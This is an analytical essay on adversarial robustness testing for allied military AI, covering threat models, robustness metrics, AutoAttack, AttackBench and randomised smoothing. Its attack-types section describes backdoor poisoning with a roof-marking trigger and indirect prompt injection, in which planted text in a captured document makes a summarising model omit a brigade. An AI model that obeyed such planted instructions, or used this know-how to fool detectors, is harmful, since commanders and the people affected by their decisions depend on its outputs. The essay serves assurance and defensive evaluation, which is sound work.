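# Adversarial robustness testing in military AI assurance, and common benchmarks among allied states

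## Why allies need to rely on each other's AI tests

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps performing when someone deliberately manipulates its inputs. Armed forces measure it by attacking their own systems in tests. Allies face a further difficulty because one state runs the tests while another state's commanders act on the system's output.

Suppose country A flies surveillance drones over a contested border area and uses a machine-learning model to pick out military vehicles in the video. A sends the results as target tracks to the command system of its ally, B, whose artillery staff plan with them. B did not build the model and has never tested it, but has a report in which A's test centre gives the model's accuracy on a set of images and states that the model resisted attempts to fool it. B has to decide whether this report is enough to justify acting on the tracks.

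A track is a sensor observation that a system has processed into an identified object, such as an aircraft or a vehicle. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO's digital arsenal* explains that Link 16, NATO's secure standard for sharing battlefield data, carries tracks because raw sensor data would have overwhelmed the computers of the 1990s. A radar system must turn its echoes into confirmed targets before it can share them, and it discards as clutter whatever it cannot identify with confidence. Similarly, B receives a label and a location for each of A's vehicle tracks, but not the video in which its own analysts might have spotted a mistake.

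B could repeat the tests, but it would need the model, the test data and people who know how to attack such models, and A may well regard the model and data as secret. B could also refuse the tracks and lose the benefit of A's drones, or it could rely on A's report. Some form of reliance would reduce duplicate testing. If each of NATO's 32 members supplied one AI system to all the others, and every recipient tested what it received, the alliance would need 992 test campaigns on top of the 32 that the suppliers run anyway.

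### Lynch's warning

In May 2026 Maj. Gen. Paul Lynch, NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, raised a closely related problem at an industry symposium in Colorado. According to Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel*, he described two members that each have an AI model trained on national imagery with that country's labelling conventions and analytical priorities. Each state sends an intelligence report to a NATO commander, and the reports contradict each other. Lynch asked which report the commander should use, on what basis and with what confidence. He said that no nation could solve this alone, and that allies would have to agree on how they train and document models, how they attribute AI-enabled products, and which confidence thresholds are usable in which context.

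Different thresholds alone can produce this contradiction. A recognition model typically gives each detection a score, and the operator chooses the score above which a detection counts. If A reports everything above 0.6 and B everything above 0.9, they can send their commander different vehicle counts from the same photograph even if neither model is faulty.

Lynch's scenario is hypothetical and involves no enemy deception. Deception would make the commander's problem harder. An enemy who can fool A's model but not B's would cause the same contradiction, and the commander could not tell from the two reports whether one model is weak, differently calibrated or under attack.

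The press accounts differ on the remedy. Military Times' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026) reports that Lynch called for one common AI model and interface across NATO. Breaking Defense quotes Lynch as asking only for common documentation of models and common interfaces. A single model would remove one source of disagreement, but it would also give an enemy a single target to study, and it would not guarantee matching results. An op-ed in Eurasia Review, *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions*, cites an experiment by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, at the setting meant to remove randomness, produced 80 different texts. The cause was how the computer grouped requests, and after the researchers corrected for it, all 1,000 matched. The experiment tested text generation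 and was not a military trial, as the op-ed concedes, but B still could not assume that its copy of A's model would behave identically.

NATO is meanwhile building the connections that will carry such outputs. At trials in Latvia in October, the alliance worked on a programme to integrate national data through modular AI tools, according to IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting*. One aim is to more than halve the time between information and decision, with humans keeping authority over engagement. Shephard Media's *NATO looks for answers to overcome standards hurdles and improve procurement* reports that officials there also presented AI as a way to join national command systems with less need for formal standardisation agreements. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's transformation command, went further in November, saying in Adevărul's *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială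 pentru a conecta sistemele de armament* that AI now makes interoperability possible and that what the allies lack is the ability to share classified data at scale.

Interoperability is the ability of different nations' systems to exchange data and work together. Vandier's optimism is plausible for the exchange of data, but software that converts country A's track format into country B's gives B no evidence of how often A's tracks are wrong. Vandier seems to accept this. *NATO warns of security risks as AI transforms modern warfare*, in The News International, quotes him calling trust the most important thing, including trust in AI agents and decision tools.

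### What B needs to find in A's report

Testing means gathering data on how a system behaves, and evaluation means judging those data against stated criteria. A's engineers test the model when they run 10,000 images through it and count the errors, and they evaluate it when they conclude that the error rate is low enough. B may reach a different conclusion from the same count, since an error rate that is tolerable for deciding where to fly the next drone may be far too high for planning artillery fire.

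Assurance is the justified confidence that test and evaluation (T&E) is meant to support. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US defence department and two research organisations that work with it, ties that confidence to a defined scope of operation and to the system's whole life. If A assured its model for farmland in summer, the assurance does not extend to B's towns in winter, and it may lapse when A retrains the model. *Assurance of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems*, a primer from Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, stresses that assurance guarantees nothing, and that people who find no negative evidence have probably not looked hard enough. By that standard, B should be worried if A's report records no failures.

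A claim that a model "resisted attack" is meaningless without a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and permitted means. The goal may be to cause a wrong output, stop the system from working, or extract secrets. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie between the two. An attacker with a copy of a model may quickly defeat it even if it withstood a week of black-box attacks.

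The group that plays the attacker is a red team. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, notes that the US military has long used red teams against its networks, and he wants specialised ones that try to trick AI systems into violating the law of armed conflict. Callahan works for Scale AI, a company with a commercial interest in AI testing. He also describes a case close to that of A and B, in which a convoy consists of identical commercial pickup trucks of a type that both civilians and irregular fighters drive. Such a convoy is hard to classify even when nobody is trying to deceive the model. Testers therefore separate adversarial robustness from natural robustness, which is how well a system keeps performing under unintended changes such as weather, sensor noise or new terrain. A system needs to be tested for both, because a good score on one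 does not establish the other.

Allies write their AI assurance rules separately. British projects follow the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), while American test teams have the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Two allies may each follow their own rules faithfully and still produce reports on different questions.

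### The main kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides the most convenient common vocabulary. It divides AI systems into predictive ones, such as A's vehicle recogniser, and generative ones, such as language models. For predictive systems, it describes evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks.

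**Evasion** alters the input to a trained model. Researchers have misled road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers, and face recognition with printed spectacle frames. The attacker does not need to see inside the model. Recent black-box techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attack developed on a substitute model often works on the real one too. An enemy might target A's model by fixing patterned panels to the roofs of its own trucks, so that the model labels the trucks as farm vehicles or misses them. B would then receive either no track or a wrong track that looks like any other.

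Real attackers often use cruder methods than researchers do. One study found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking and blurring, not by mathematical optimisation. If one ally's red team tried only optimised patterns, its report does not cover simple methods such as hiding a target with a tarpaulin or mud.

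**Poisoning** happens earlier, during training. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants training examples that carry a trigger. In the first demonstration, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels, and the classifier learned to associate the patch with the attacker's chosen class. An enemy who slipped such images into A's training set could make the model classify every vehicle with a certain roof marking as a civilian lorry. A's ordinary test images would not contain the marking, so the model could still pass with a high score. Vassilev and colleagues point out that poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The real cases they list, including Microsoft's Tay chatbot and Google's spam filter, involved systems that kept learning from new data. A would run a similar risk if it retrained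 its model on footage from the front, because the enemy chooses which vehicles pass the camera there.

**Privacy attacks** extract information about a model or its training data. Membership inference establishes whether a particular record was in the training data, which in A's case could reveal which enemy vehicles A had photographed. Model extraction recovers details of the model itself, such as its structure, which attackers can often use to mount stronger white-box evasion attacks.

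Generative models can also be attacked through language. A language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, so text meant as data can work as a command. In **direct prompt injection**, the attacker is the user, who types instructions that override the developer's. In **indirect prompt injection**, a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will process, and the legitimate user is often the victim. For example, if B's staff use a language model to summarise the day's reports, a captured document could contain an instruction to omit a certain brigade. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that make a model suppress sources or summarise them wrongly. If the model is an agent, which can use software tools and take actions, the planted text may also trigger an action.

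This is a practical concern because NATO itself uses language models. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*, OpenAI says NATO uses up to 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) a month through the company's work with the alliance's communications agency. The tasks OpenAI lists include investigating suspicious activity, which presumably means giving the model material that attackers wrote.

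### Why ordinary software testing misses these attacks

Some AI consists of rules that people wrote, and the US Department of Defense treats it as "just software" for testing purposes. In machine learning, a model derives its own procedure from examples. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, few of which are easy to interpret. When conventional code fails, a tester can usually trace the error to a line that can be corrected, but a model trained to recognise tanks has no line that defines a tank. The department concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because they are sensitive to small changes in input. Test teams therefore struggle to generalise from particular tests to the evaluation that a decision maker needs.

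Another reason is that a model's average accuracy puts no limit on the damage an enemy can cause. Suppose A's model labels 98 of every 100 randomly chosen test images correctly. That figure estimates its performance on similar images in future. But an enemy looks for the kind of image on which the model fails, or makes a new kind, and then puts the same pattern on every truck it owns.

Existing test bodies can each approve a system within their own remit and still miss its vulnerability to manipulated inputs. Kapusta and colleagues describe a penetration-testing team that looks for familiar software flaws but does not check whether slightly altered input data could force a wrong classification. A safety board, meanwhile, confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable but does not consider that a malicious sensor feed could steer it into a dangerous manoeuvre.

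Cyber defenders can often repair a flaw once they know of it, but building AI models that resist evasion and stay accurate remains an open problem. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI's vulnerabilities differ from existing cyber risks in their consequences, not in kind. This argument has some merit, since Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection with a decades-old way of attacking databases. Even so, A will probably field its model with weaknesses that it cannot remove, so B needs to know how large they are.

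### A proposal in three parts

One proposal for dealing with this starts with shared adversarial tests. Allies would attack their models under the same threat models, on agreed data, and score the results by the same rules. Vassilev and colleagues observe that published results on defences are routinely impossible to compare, because researchers start from different assumptions and use different methods. With a shared test, B could compare A's score with that of its own model.

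However, tactics, terrain and software versions change after a system is scored, and Callahan calls a single check before deployment dangerously insufficient. The second part is therefore automated anomaly detection, which flags inputs or behaviour unlike those for which the system was tested. A could attach such a flag to a track, so that B's staff would know to ask for the video before acting. Anomaly detection is not enough on its own, because detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as classifying them correctly.

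Joint test protocols, the third part, would set out who runs the tests, what they record and who may see the results. The goal is mutual recognition, under which B accepts A's results without repeating the tests. NATO can draw on its experience with hundreds of standardisation agreements in fields such as air defence and data formats, and its 2024 AI strategy already calls for verifiable testing. But A has reason to withhold the most useful part of its report, the list of patterns that fool the model, because an enemy would want that part most. This problem hardly arises with data formats.

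## How adversarial robustness is defined and measured

Suppose one state reports that a model labels 70% of test images correctly under attack. An ally can interpret this figure only if it knows which changes to the images the attackers were allowed to make and how hard the testers searched for the most damaging one.

### Worst-case accuracy over a permitted set

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the threat model for an image classifier as a set of images. The attacker may replace an image x that the classifier labels correctly with any valid image z whose distance from x is at most ε. If any z in this set gets a different label, it is an adversarial example, and the model is not robust at x.

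Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and for which no adversarial example exists. For n test images xᵢ with true labels yᵢ:

robust accuracy(ε) = (1/n) · Σᵢ min { 1[g(z) = yᵢ] : z in S(xᵢ, ε) }

Here S(xᵢ, ε) is the permitted set around image i, g(z) is the label the model gives to z, and 1[...] equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. The minimum makes this a worst-case measure, because a single permitted change that produces a wrong label sets the image's score to 0, even if all the others are harmless. At ε = 0 the set contains only the original image, and the formula gives ordinary accuracy, which researchers call clean accuracy.

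The meaning of ε depends on how the tester measures distance. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance between two images is the largest change to any pixel value, so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Under the ℓ2 norm, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few values a lot or many values a little. The ℓ0 norm counts how many values have changed. A robust accuracy of 70% is therefore hard to interpret without both the norm and ε.

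The attack success rate depends on which images are counted. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) defines robust accuracy as one minus the attack success rate, so an image the model mislabels without any attack counts as a success for the attacker. Other testers might count only the images the model labelled correctly before the attack. If a model gets 90 of 100 images right and an attack reduces this to 63, the success rate is 37% by the first method and 30% by the second.

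Natural robustness is an average rather than a minimum. Testers add fog, blur or sensor noise of a given strength, without searching for the version that does the most damage to each image, and count how many of the altered images the model still labels correctly. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the one international robustness standard the EU has adopted so far describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no test could establish. It argues that an assessment has to specify the "robustness of what" and the "robustness to what". In A's case, the "robustness of what" might be the share of real vehicles that the model finds or the share of its detections that are real vehicles. B's artillery staff would probably care more about the share of detections that are real.

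An attack can affect a classifier far more than random noise of the same size. For example, a simple classifier might take the 3,072 values of a tiny colour image (32 × 32 pixels, three colours), multiply each by +1 or −1, add them up and choose the label by the sign of the total. If random noise moves every value up or down by 8/255, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically shifts by about 1.7. An attacker who knows the weights can make every change push the total in the same direction, shifting it by about 96, or 55 times as much, without changing any value by more than 8/255. A model could therefore pass many random noise tests and still be vulnerable to attack.

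### Finding the worst case with gradients

A neural network has no such simple list of weights from pixels to labels, but an attacker with white-box access can compute a local substitute. The attacker starts with a loss function, which grows as the model becomes less confident in the correct label. This is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that value increased slightly. Engineers use gradients of the same loss to train the model, but they adjust the parameters to reduce the loss, while the attacker adjusts the image to increase it.

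The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where L is the loss and ∇ₓL its gradient with respect to the image. With ε = 8/255, every value with a positive gradient goes up by 8 steps and every value with a negative gradient goes down by 8, whether the gradient is large or tiny. For the adding-up classifier above, this is the best possible attack. In a neural network, however, the gradient changes as the image changes, so a direction that raises the loss near x may no longer raise it at the far edge of the permitted set.

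Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps. The attacker begins at x or at a random point in the permitted set, computes the gradient there, and moves every value by a small step η in the direction that raises the loss. If a value has now drifted more than 8 steps from the original, the attacker sets it back to exactly 8. This correction is the projection. The attacker then computes a new gradient at the new point and repeats the procedure, often for 100 rounds or more:

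xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

where P is the projection back into the set. Despite the name, the attacker climbs the loss rather than descending it.

If projected gradient descent (PGD) finds an altered version of an image that the model misclassifies, the model is not robust on that image, and a second party could confirm this by running the model once. If PGD finds nothing, an adversarial example may still exist, because the attacker may have used too few steps or steps of the wrong size. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower that bound.

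Croce and Hein show how easily PGD can fail. It normally uses a fixed step size, and the loss often stops rising after a few iterations, so running many iterations does not make the attack strong. The cross-entropy loss can also fail, because the computer may round its gradient to zero when the model is almost certain of the correct label. On one model, even an improved version of PGD using this loss left 79.67% of the images correctly labelled, while a combination of attacks reduced the figure to 40.22%. Dividing all of the model's output scores by a constant, which does not change its labels, was enough to restore most of the gradient and make PGD far more effective.

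### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They start with large steps, halve the step when progress stalls, and resume from the best image found so far. One uses cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss based on ratios between the output scores, so rescaling the scores has no effect. A third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

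An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using all four matters because each can fail badly by itself. Against one published defence, the cross-entropy attack left 89.48% of images correctly labelled, while two of the others left none.

Croce and Hein then re-tested 49 models from recent papers. Each model always gives the same output for the same image. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for 48 of them, and the difference for the other was 0.03 percentage points. The papers had overstated robustness by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 points in 8. One model had a reported robust accuracy of 64.25% on handwritten digits, and AutoAttack reduced it to zero. The researchers had tested their own defences with attacks that were too weak. Nothing suggests they were dishonest, and A's test centre could make the same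 mistake.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists the accuracy of defended models under AutoAttack and ranks them by the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced. Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes that include aircraft, ships and trucks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. As of April 2026, the best model had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, compared with 44.04% for the 2018 model that made PGD popular as a training method and 0.0% for an undefended model with a clean accuracy of 94.78%. No entry in the top ten is newer than 2024.

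The most robust models rely on adversarial training, in which engineers attack the model during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. This takes a lot of computation because every training step includes an attack. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the method also scales poorly to larger models, and its protection does not carry over from one threat model to another.

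RobustBench has corrected some of its AutoAttack figures. One entry had a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack designed for that model's unusual component reduced it to 73.10%. Another fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers attacked a related model and transferred the resulting images. A third fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The leaderboard therefore lists the AutoAttack result and the lowest known robust accuracy in separate columns, and it flags entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. If the allies adopt a standard attack, they should do the same.

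### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Gradient masking causes many of the overstated results. A defence that masks the gradient makes it useless for finding adversarial examples, but can leave all of those examples in place.

Suppose A's engineers round every pixel value to one of ten levels before the model processes the image. A very small change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and PGD's steps do not change the image. A's testers would record almost no loss of accuracy. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradient, then test the resulting image on the full system. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence.

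*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one major machine-learning conference that were claimed to withstand white-box attacks but had no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sorts the masking mechanisms into three types. Some defences make the gradient incorrect or non-existent, for example by rounding. Some add randomness, so the gradient changes direction each time it is computed, and an attacker can respond by averaging many gradients at the same image. Others run the image through so many successive computations that the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows out of control.

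After this, researchers began to attack their own defences adaptively, but the results were not much better. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences whose developers had attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. The researchers conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and that someone must tune each one to the defence.

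This is a problem for the proposal for shared tests, because a test that every ally can run in the same way has to be largely automatic. AutoAttack is useful as a minimum test, as Croce and Hein also describe it. A model that fails it is certainly weak, but when a model passes, a skilled attacker still has to spend time testing its particular defence, and two such attackers may not do equally well.

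An attacker who can see inside the model should never do worse than one who cannot, so *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats it as a strong sign of masking when black-box attacks succeed and white-box attacks fail. The digit model whose accuracy fell to zero showed this pattern. It still classified 30.50% of the images correctly under the gradient attack with the cross-entropy loss, but none under the black-box Square Attack. Finding no warning signs is less informative. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that researchers had come to treat a list of five such signs as a sufficient test, although some masked defences show none of them.

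Researchers have continued to break defences. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review and testing toolkit by an independent researcher, describes recent work by Kassis and colleagues on diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean each input before classification. Kassis and colleagues found that the defence's apparent robustness collapsed once they computed the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly. *AUTO-ART* also cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Older robustness figures, including AutoAttack's, are therefore probably somewhat too high.

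### AttackBench: testing the attacks themselves

Testers can mismeasure robustness by choosing the wrong attack or by running a poor implementation of the right one. Most download attack code from public libraries rather than writing their own, and AttackBench measures how well these implementations perform.

Cinà and colleagues collected 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks from six libraries and the original researchers' code. They ran these implementations with default settings against five CIFAR-10 models and four models for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but left out some of the weaker ones on ImageNet to save computing time. Most of the models had some form of defence. Each attack could make up to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both those that compute a label and those that compute a gradient. The benchmark software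 counted the passes itself and kept the best adversarial image found, since many implementations return only the last one.

The score is called optimality. For each attack on each model, Cinà and colleagues plot robust accuracy against ε, which gives a curve that falls as the attacker's budget grows. They also build a curve for an ideal attacker by taking, for every image, the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. An attack's score depends on how close its curve lies to the ideal one:

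optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ·ε₀ − area under the ideal curve)

Here ρ is clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the ideal attacker defeats the model on every image. The product ρ·ε₀ is the area that an attack that never succeeds would leave. If this area is 9, and the ideal attack leaves 3 while the tested attack leaves 6, the optimality is (9 − 6)/(9 − 3), or 50%. The final score is the average optimality over the models.

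The same attack could score very differently depending on which implementation was used. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ1 norm (the sum of all the changes), the original version of APGD, the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack, scored 90.9%, while the version in a library called ART scored 26%. The ART version restarted the attack from five random points instead of one, which used up the query budget before the attack had explored smaller changes. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original scored 39.1%, against 97% for the version in another library, AdvLib. The original used the cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used the ratio-based loss. No library was best at everything, so the allies could not solve this problem just by agreeing on one.

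FGSM scored 62.9% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, while the best versions of APGD scored over 97%. A report that relies on FGSM alone is therefore very weak evidence of robustness.

Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors, including attacks that crashed on certain images. They found other failures with a simple check. If there is no limit on the size of the change, an attack should succeed every time, since the attacker may replace the image entirely. Under these conditions, one library's version of the BB attack succeeded on only 42.9% of the CIFAR-10 images. B could ask for this check in any report, and A could run it with very little effort.

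A follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), examines how far the tests used to certify adversarial robustness can be trusted. It warns that a model certified with a poor attack may be easy to fool with a better one. For B, this means that "tested with APGD" does not describe a test adequately. The report should also give the library, its version, the loss, the number of restarts, the query budget and, ideally, the code.

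The gap between 90.9% and 26% is not a direct measure of error in robust accuracy, because optimality averages over many values of ε and the fixed query budget penalised the restarts. A tester with more computing time might have got much better results from the ART version. AttackBench also covers only image classifiers and gradient-based attacks. Even so, two honest laboratories could easily report different figures for the same model under the same threat model.

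### Randomised smoothing and certified robustness

Certified robustness methods try to prove that no permitted change can alter the label, rather than searching for attacks. Exact methods can decide this for an individual image, but as of 2019 nobody had made them work on networks larger than moderate size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave a guarantee that works for a network of any size.

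Their method wraps an ordinary classifier, the base classifier, in a voting procedure. The computer makes many copies of the image, adds independent random noise to every pixel value in each copy, and has the base classifier label all of them. The resulting system, called the smoothed classifier, returns the most common label. The noise follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.5 makes many images hard for a person to recognise, so engineers have to train the base classifier on noisy images.

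Suppose the base classifier labels a noisy copy of A's image as "truck" with probability p. If p is greater than one half, the smoothed classifier's answer will stay "truck" for every change whose ℓ2 size is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For p = 0.9 this number is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64.

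The proof is based on the worst base classifier that fits the known facts. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image, and 90% of the cloud gets the label "truck". When the attacker changes the image, the whole cloud moves with it. Cohen and colleagues show that the most vulnerable arrangement is a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change, with "truck" on one side and every other label on the other. For 90% of the cloud to lie on the "truck" side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, or a distance of 0.64. If the attacker moves the image half this distance, about 74% of the copies are still on the "truck" side. At 0.64 the share is exactly 50%, and another label can win only beyond this point. Any other base classifier with the same p would resist at least as well.

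The radius depends strongly on p. At p = 0.99 it rises to 1.16, and at p = 0.5 it falls to zero. If the testers also know the probability of the second most likely label, they can use a more general formula that may give a larger radius.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to estimate its probability, then put a cautious lower estimate of p into the formula. The chance that the procedure returned a false radius was at most 0.1% per image. Each ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. Newer hardware is faster, but A could hardly certify every frame of a live drone video this way.

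A could use far fewer copies if it wanted only the label. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the method gave no answer on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. An attacker can produce close votes with changes smaller than the certified radius. B would then receive no track instead of a wrong one, which is better for the artillery staff but might still suit an enemy who only wants to hide a truck.

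### Upper and lower bounds

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the model labels correctly with a certificate of at least that size. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because the method may fail to certify an image that no attacker could in fact change successfully. Together with the upper bound from attacks, this gives

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

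provided that all three refer to the same model, norm and ε. The bounds can be close. RobustBench lists a small network trained for verification with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%. No future attack within that threat model can take the figure below 32.24%, assuming that the proof is correct. For another verified model, which recognises handwritten digits, the proven bound was 93.32% and AutoAttack gave 93.96%. The original paper had reported 96.38%, which the stronger attacks showed to be too high.

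The top model on the leaderboard has no such lower bound listed. Its 73.71% is the best result attackers have managed so far, and the true figure could be anywhere from there down to zero. It is probably not near zero, because many people have attacked models of this type and adversarial training has held up better than other defences. But this is a judgement about the attackers' skill and effort, whereas 32.24% is a mathematical result. If A's report puts both kinds of figure in a column headed "robustness", B cannot compare them.

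Certificates also depend on the verification software being correct. Talluri cites a test suite, SoundnessBench, that found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks. A false certificate is more dangerous than a weak attack because readers tend to take a proof at face value.

Testers know the true label of every test image, so they count only correct labels as certified. When A's drone films a new vehicle in the field, nobody knows the true label. The smoothing procedure will still return a radius, but this shows only that the label is stable. The procedure can therefore certify a wrong label, such as "timber lorry" for a rocket launcher.

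### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust models usually perform worse on ordinary images, and for certified models the loss is large. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier with noise level σ = 0.25 had a clean accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1.0, certified accuracy was 12% at radius 3.0, but clean accuracy fell to 44%. More noise allows certification at larger radii but destroys more of the detail the classifier needs.

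Whether the loss is worth it depends on how often the enemy attacks. Let q be the share of images that an attacker has altered as effectively as the strongest known attack would. A model's expected accuracy is then (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy. The table compares three defended models from RobustBench with the ordinary model, and its last column gives the value of q above which each defended model does better.

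| CIFAR-10 model (ℓ∞, ε = 8/255) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under strongest known attack | Better than the ordinary model if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | n/a |
| Adversarial training with PGD (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 15% |
| Best entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 1.5% |
| Small verified network (2020) | 44.73% | 32.64% | 61% |

Adversarial training now reduces clean accuracy much less than it used to. The best entry loses only 1.1 points, although its developers needed 300 million additional synthetic images to train it. Generating that many realistic images of military vehicles may be hard. The verified network is a poor choice unless most of the images have been adversarially altered.

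These figures come from small images in ten classes, and robustness is harder to achieve on larger images. One adversarially trained ImageNet model that Croce and Hein tested had a clean accuracy of 63.4% and a robust accuracy of 27.6% under an ℓ∞ budget of only 4/255. The calculation also treats all images as equally important. An enemy would alter images of its air-defence launchers but not of its field kitchens, so A might reasonably accept the loss of clean accuracy even if attacks were very rare.

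### An unnoticeable change outside the bound

All of these results hold only within the permitted set, which is a poor match for what people can notice. Suppose A's model takes images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 values in total, and one image has a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.64. If every value is raised by one step out of 255, no analyst would notice the change in brightness, but its ℓ2 size is √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52, which is more than twice the certified radius. The certificate does cover a change of 160 steps to a single pixel value, which an analyst might well see as a coloured speck.

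The ℓ∞ norm works better for this example, since a one-step change is well within a budget of 8. But shifting the whole image sideways by one pixel, which makes no visible difference to an analyst, may change some pixel values by 100 steps where a dark hull meets bright sand. The shifted image is then far outside the ℓ∞ set and usually outside the ℓ2 set as well.

The model may label both altered images correctly, but the robustness result does not apply to them because they are outside the bound. If the model fails on the shifted image, its certificate is still mathematically correct and A's report is still accurate. But B would be right to feel misled if it had understood "robust" to mean that no invisible change could make the model fail.

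Researchers have exploited this gap. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the "Shadow Attack", which Ghiasi and colleagues designed to break certified defences. The attack makes smooth changes that are mathematically large but hard to see, and the defended classifier can return a wrong label with a convincing certificate. The theorem still holds because the certificate applies to the neighbourhood of the altered image.

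The definition of robust accuracy still holds despite this objection, because it works for any permitted set. A could add small shifts, rotations and changes of brightness to S without changing the formula. The result, however, is difficult to measure. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if the testers know nothing about the base classifier except its label probabilities, Gaussian smoothing can guarantee robustness only within an ℓ2 ball. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other researchers' work on regions of different shapes, but nobody has a formula for the set of all changes that a human would overlook.

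Attack tests can more easily cover a wider set of attacks. Talluri cites a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging type, the models did worse than random guessing. This is a severe test, particularly at the higher strengths, but an enemy could also choose its method.

A should probably report a separate result for each kind of change, plus a combined result that counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them. B should also treat a small ε as a convenience for testers, because an enemy has no reason to stay within it. A painted panel on a truck roof that fills 20 × 20 pixels and changes each value by 100 steps has an ℓ2 size of about 13.6, roughly 21 times the certified radius in the example.

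## Attacks on sensors and vehicles in the field

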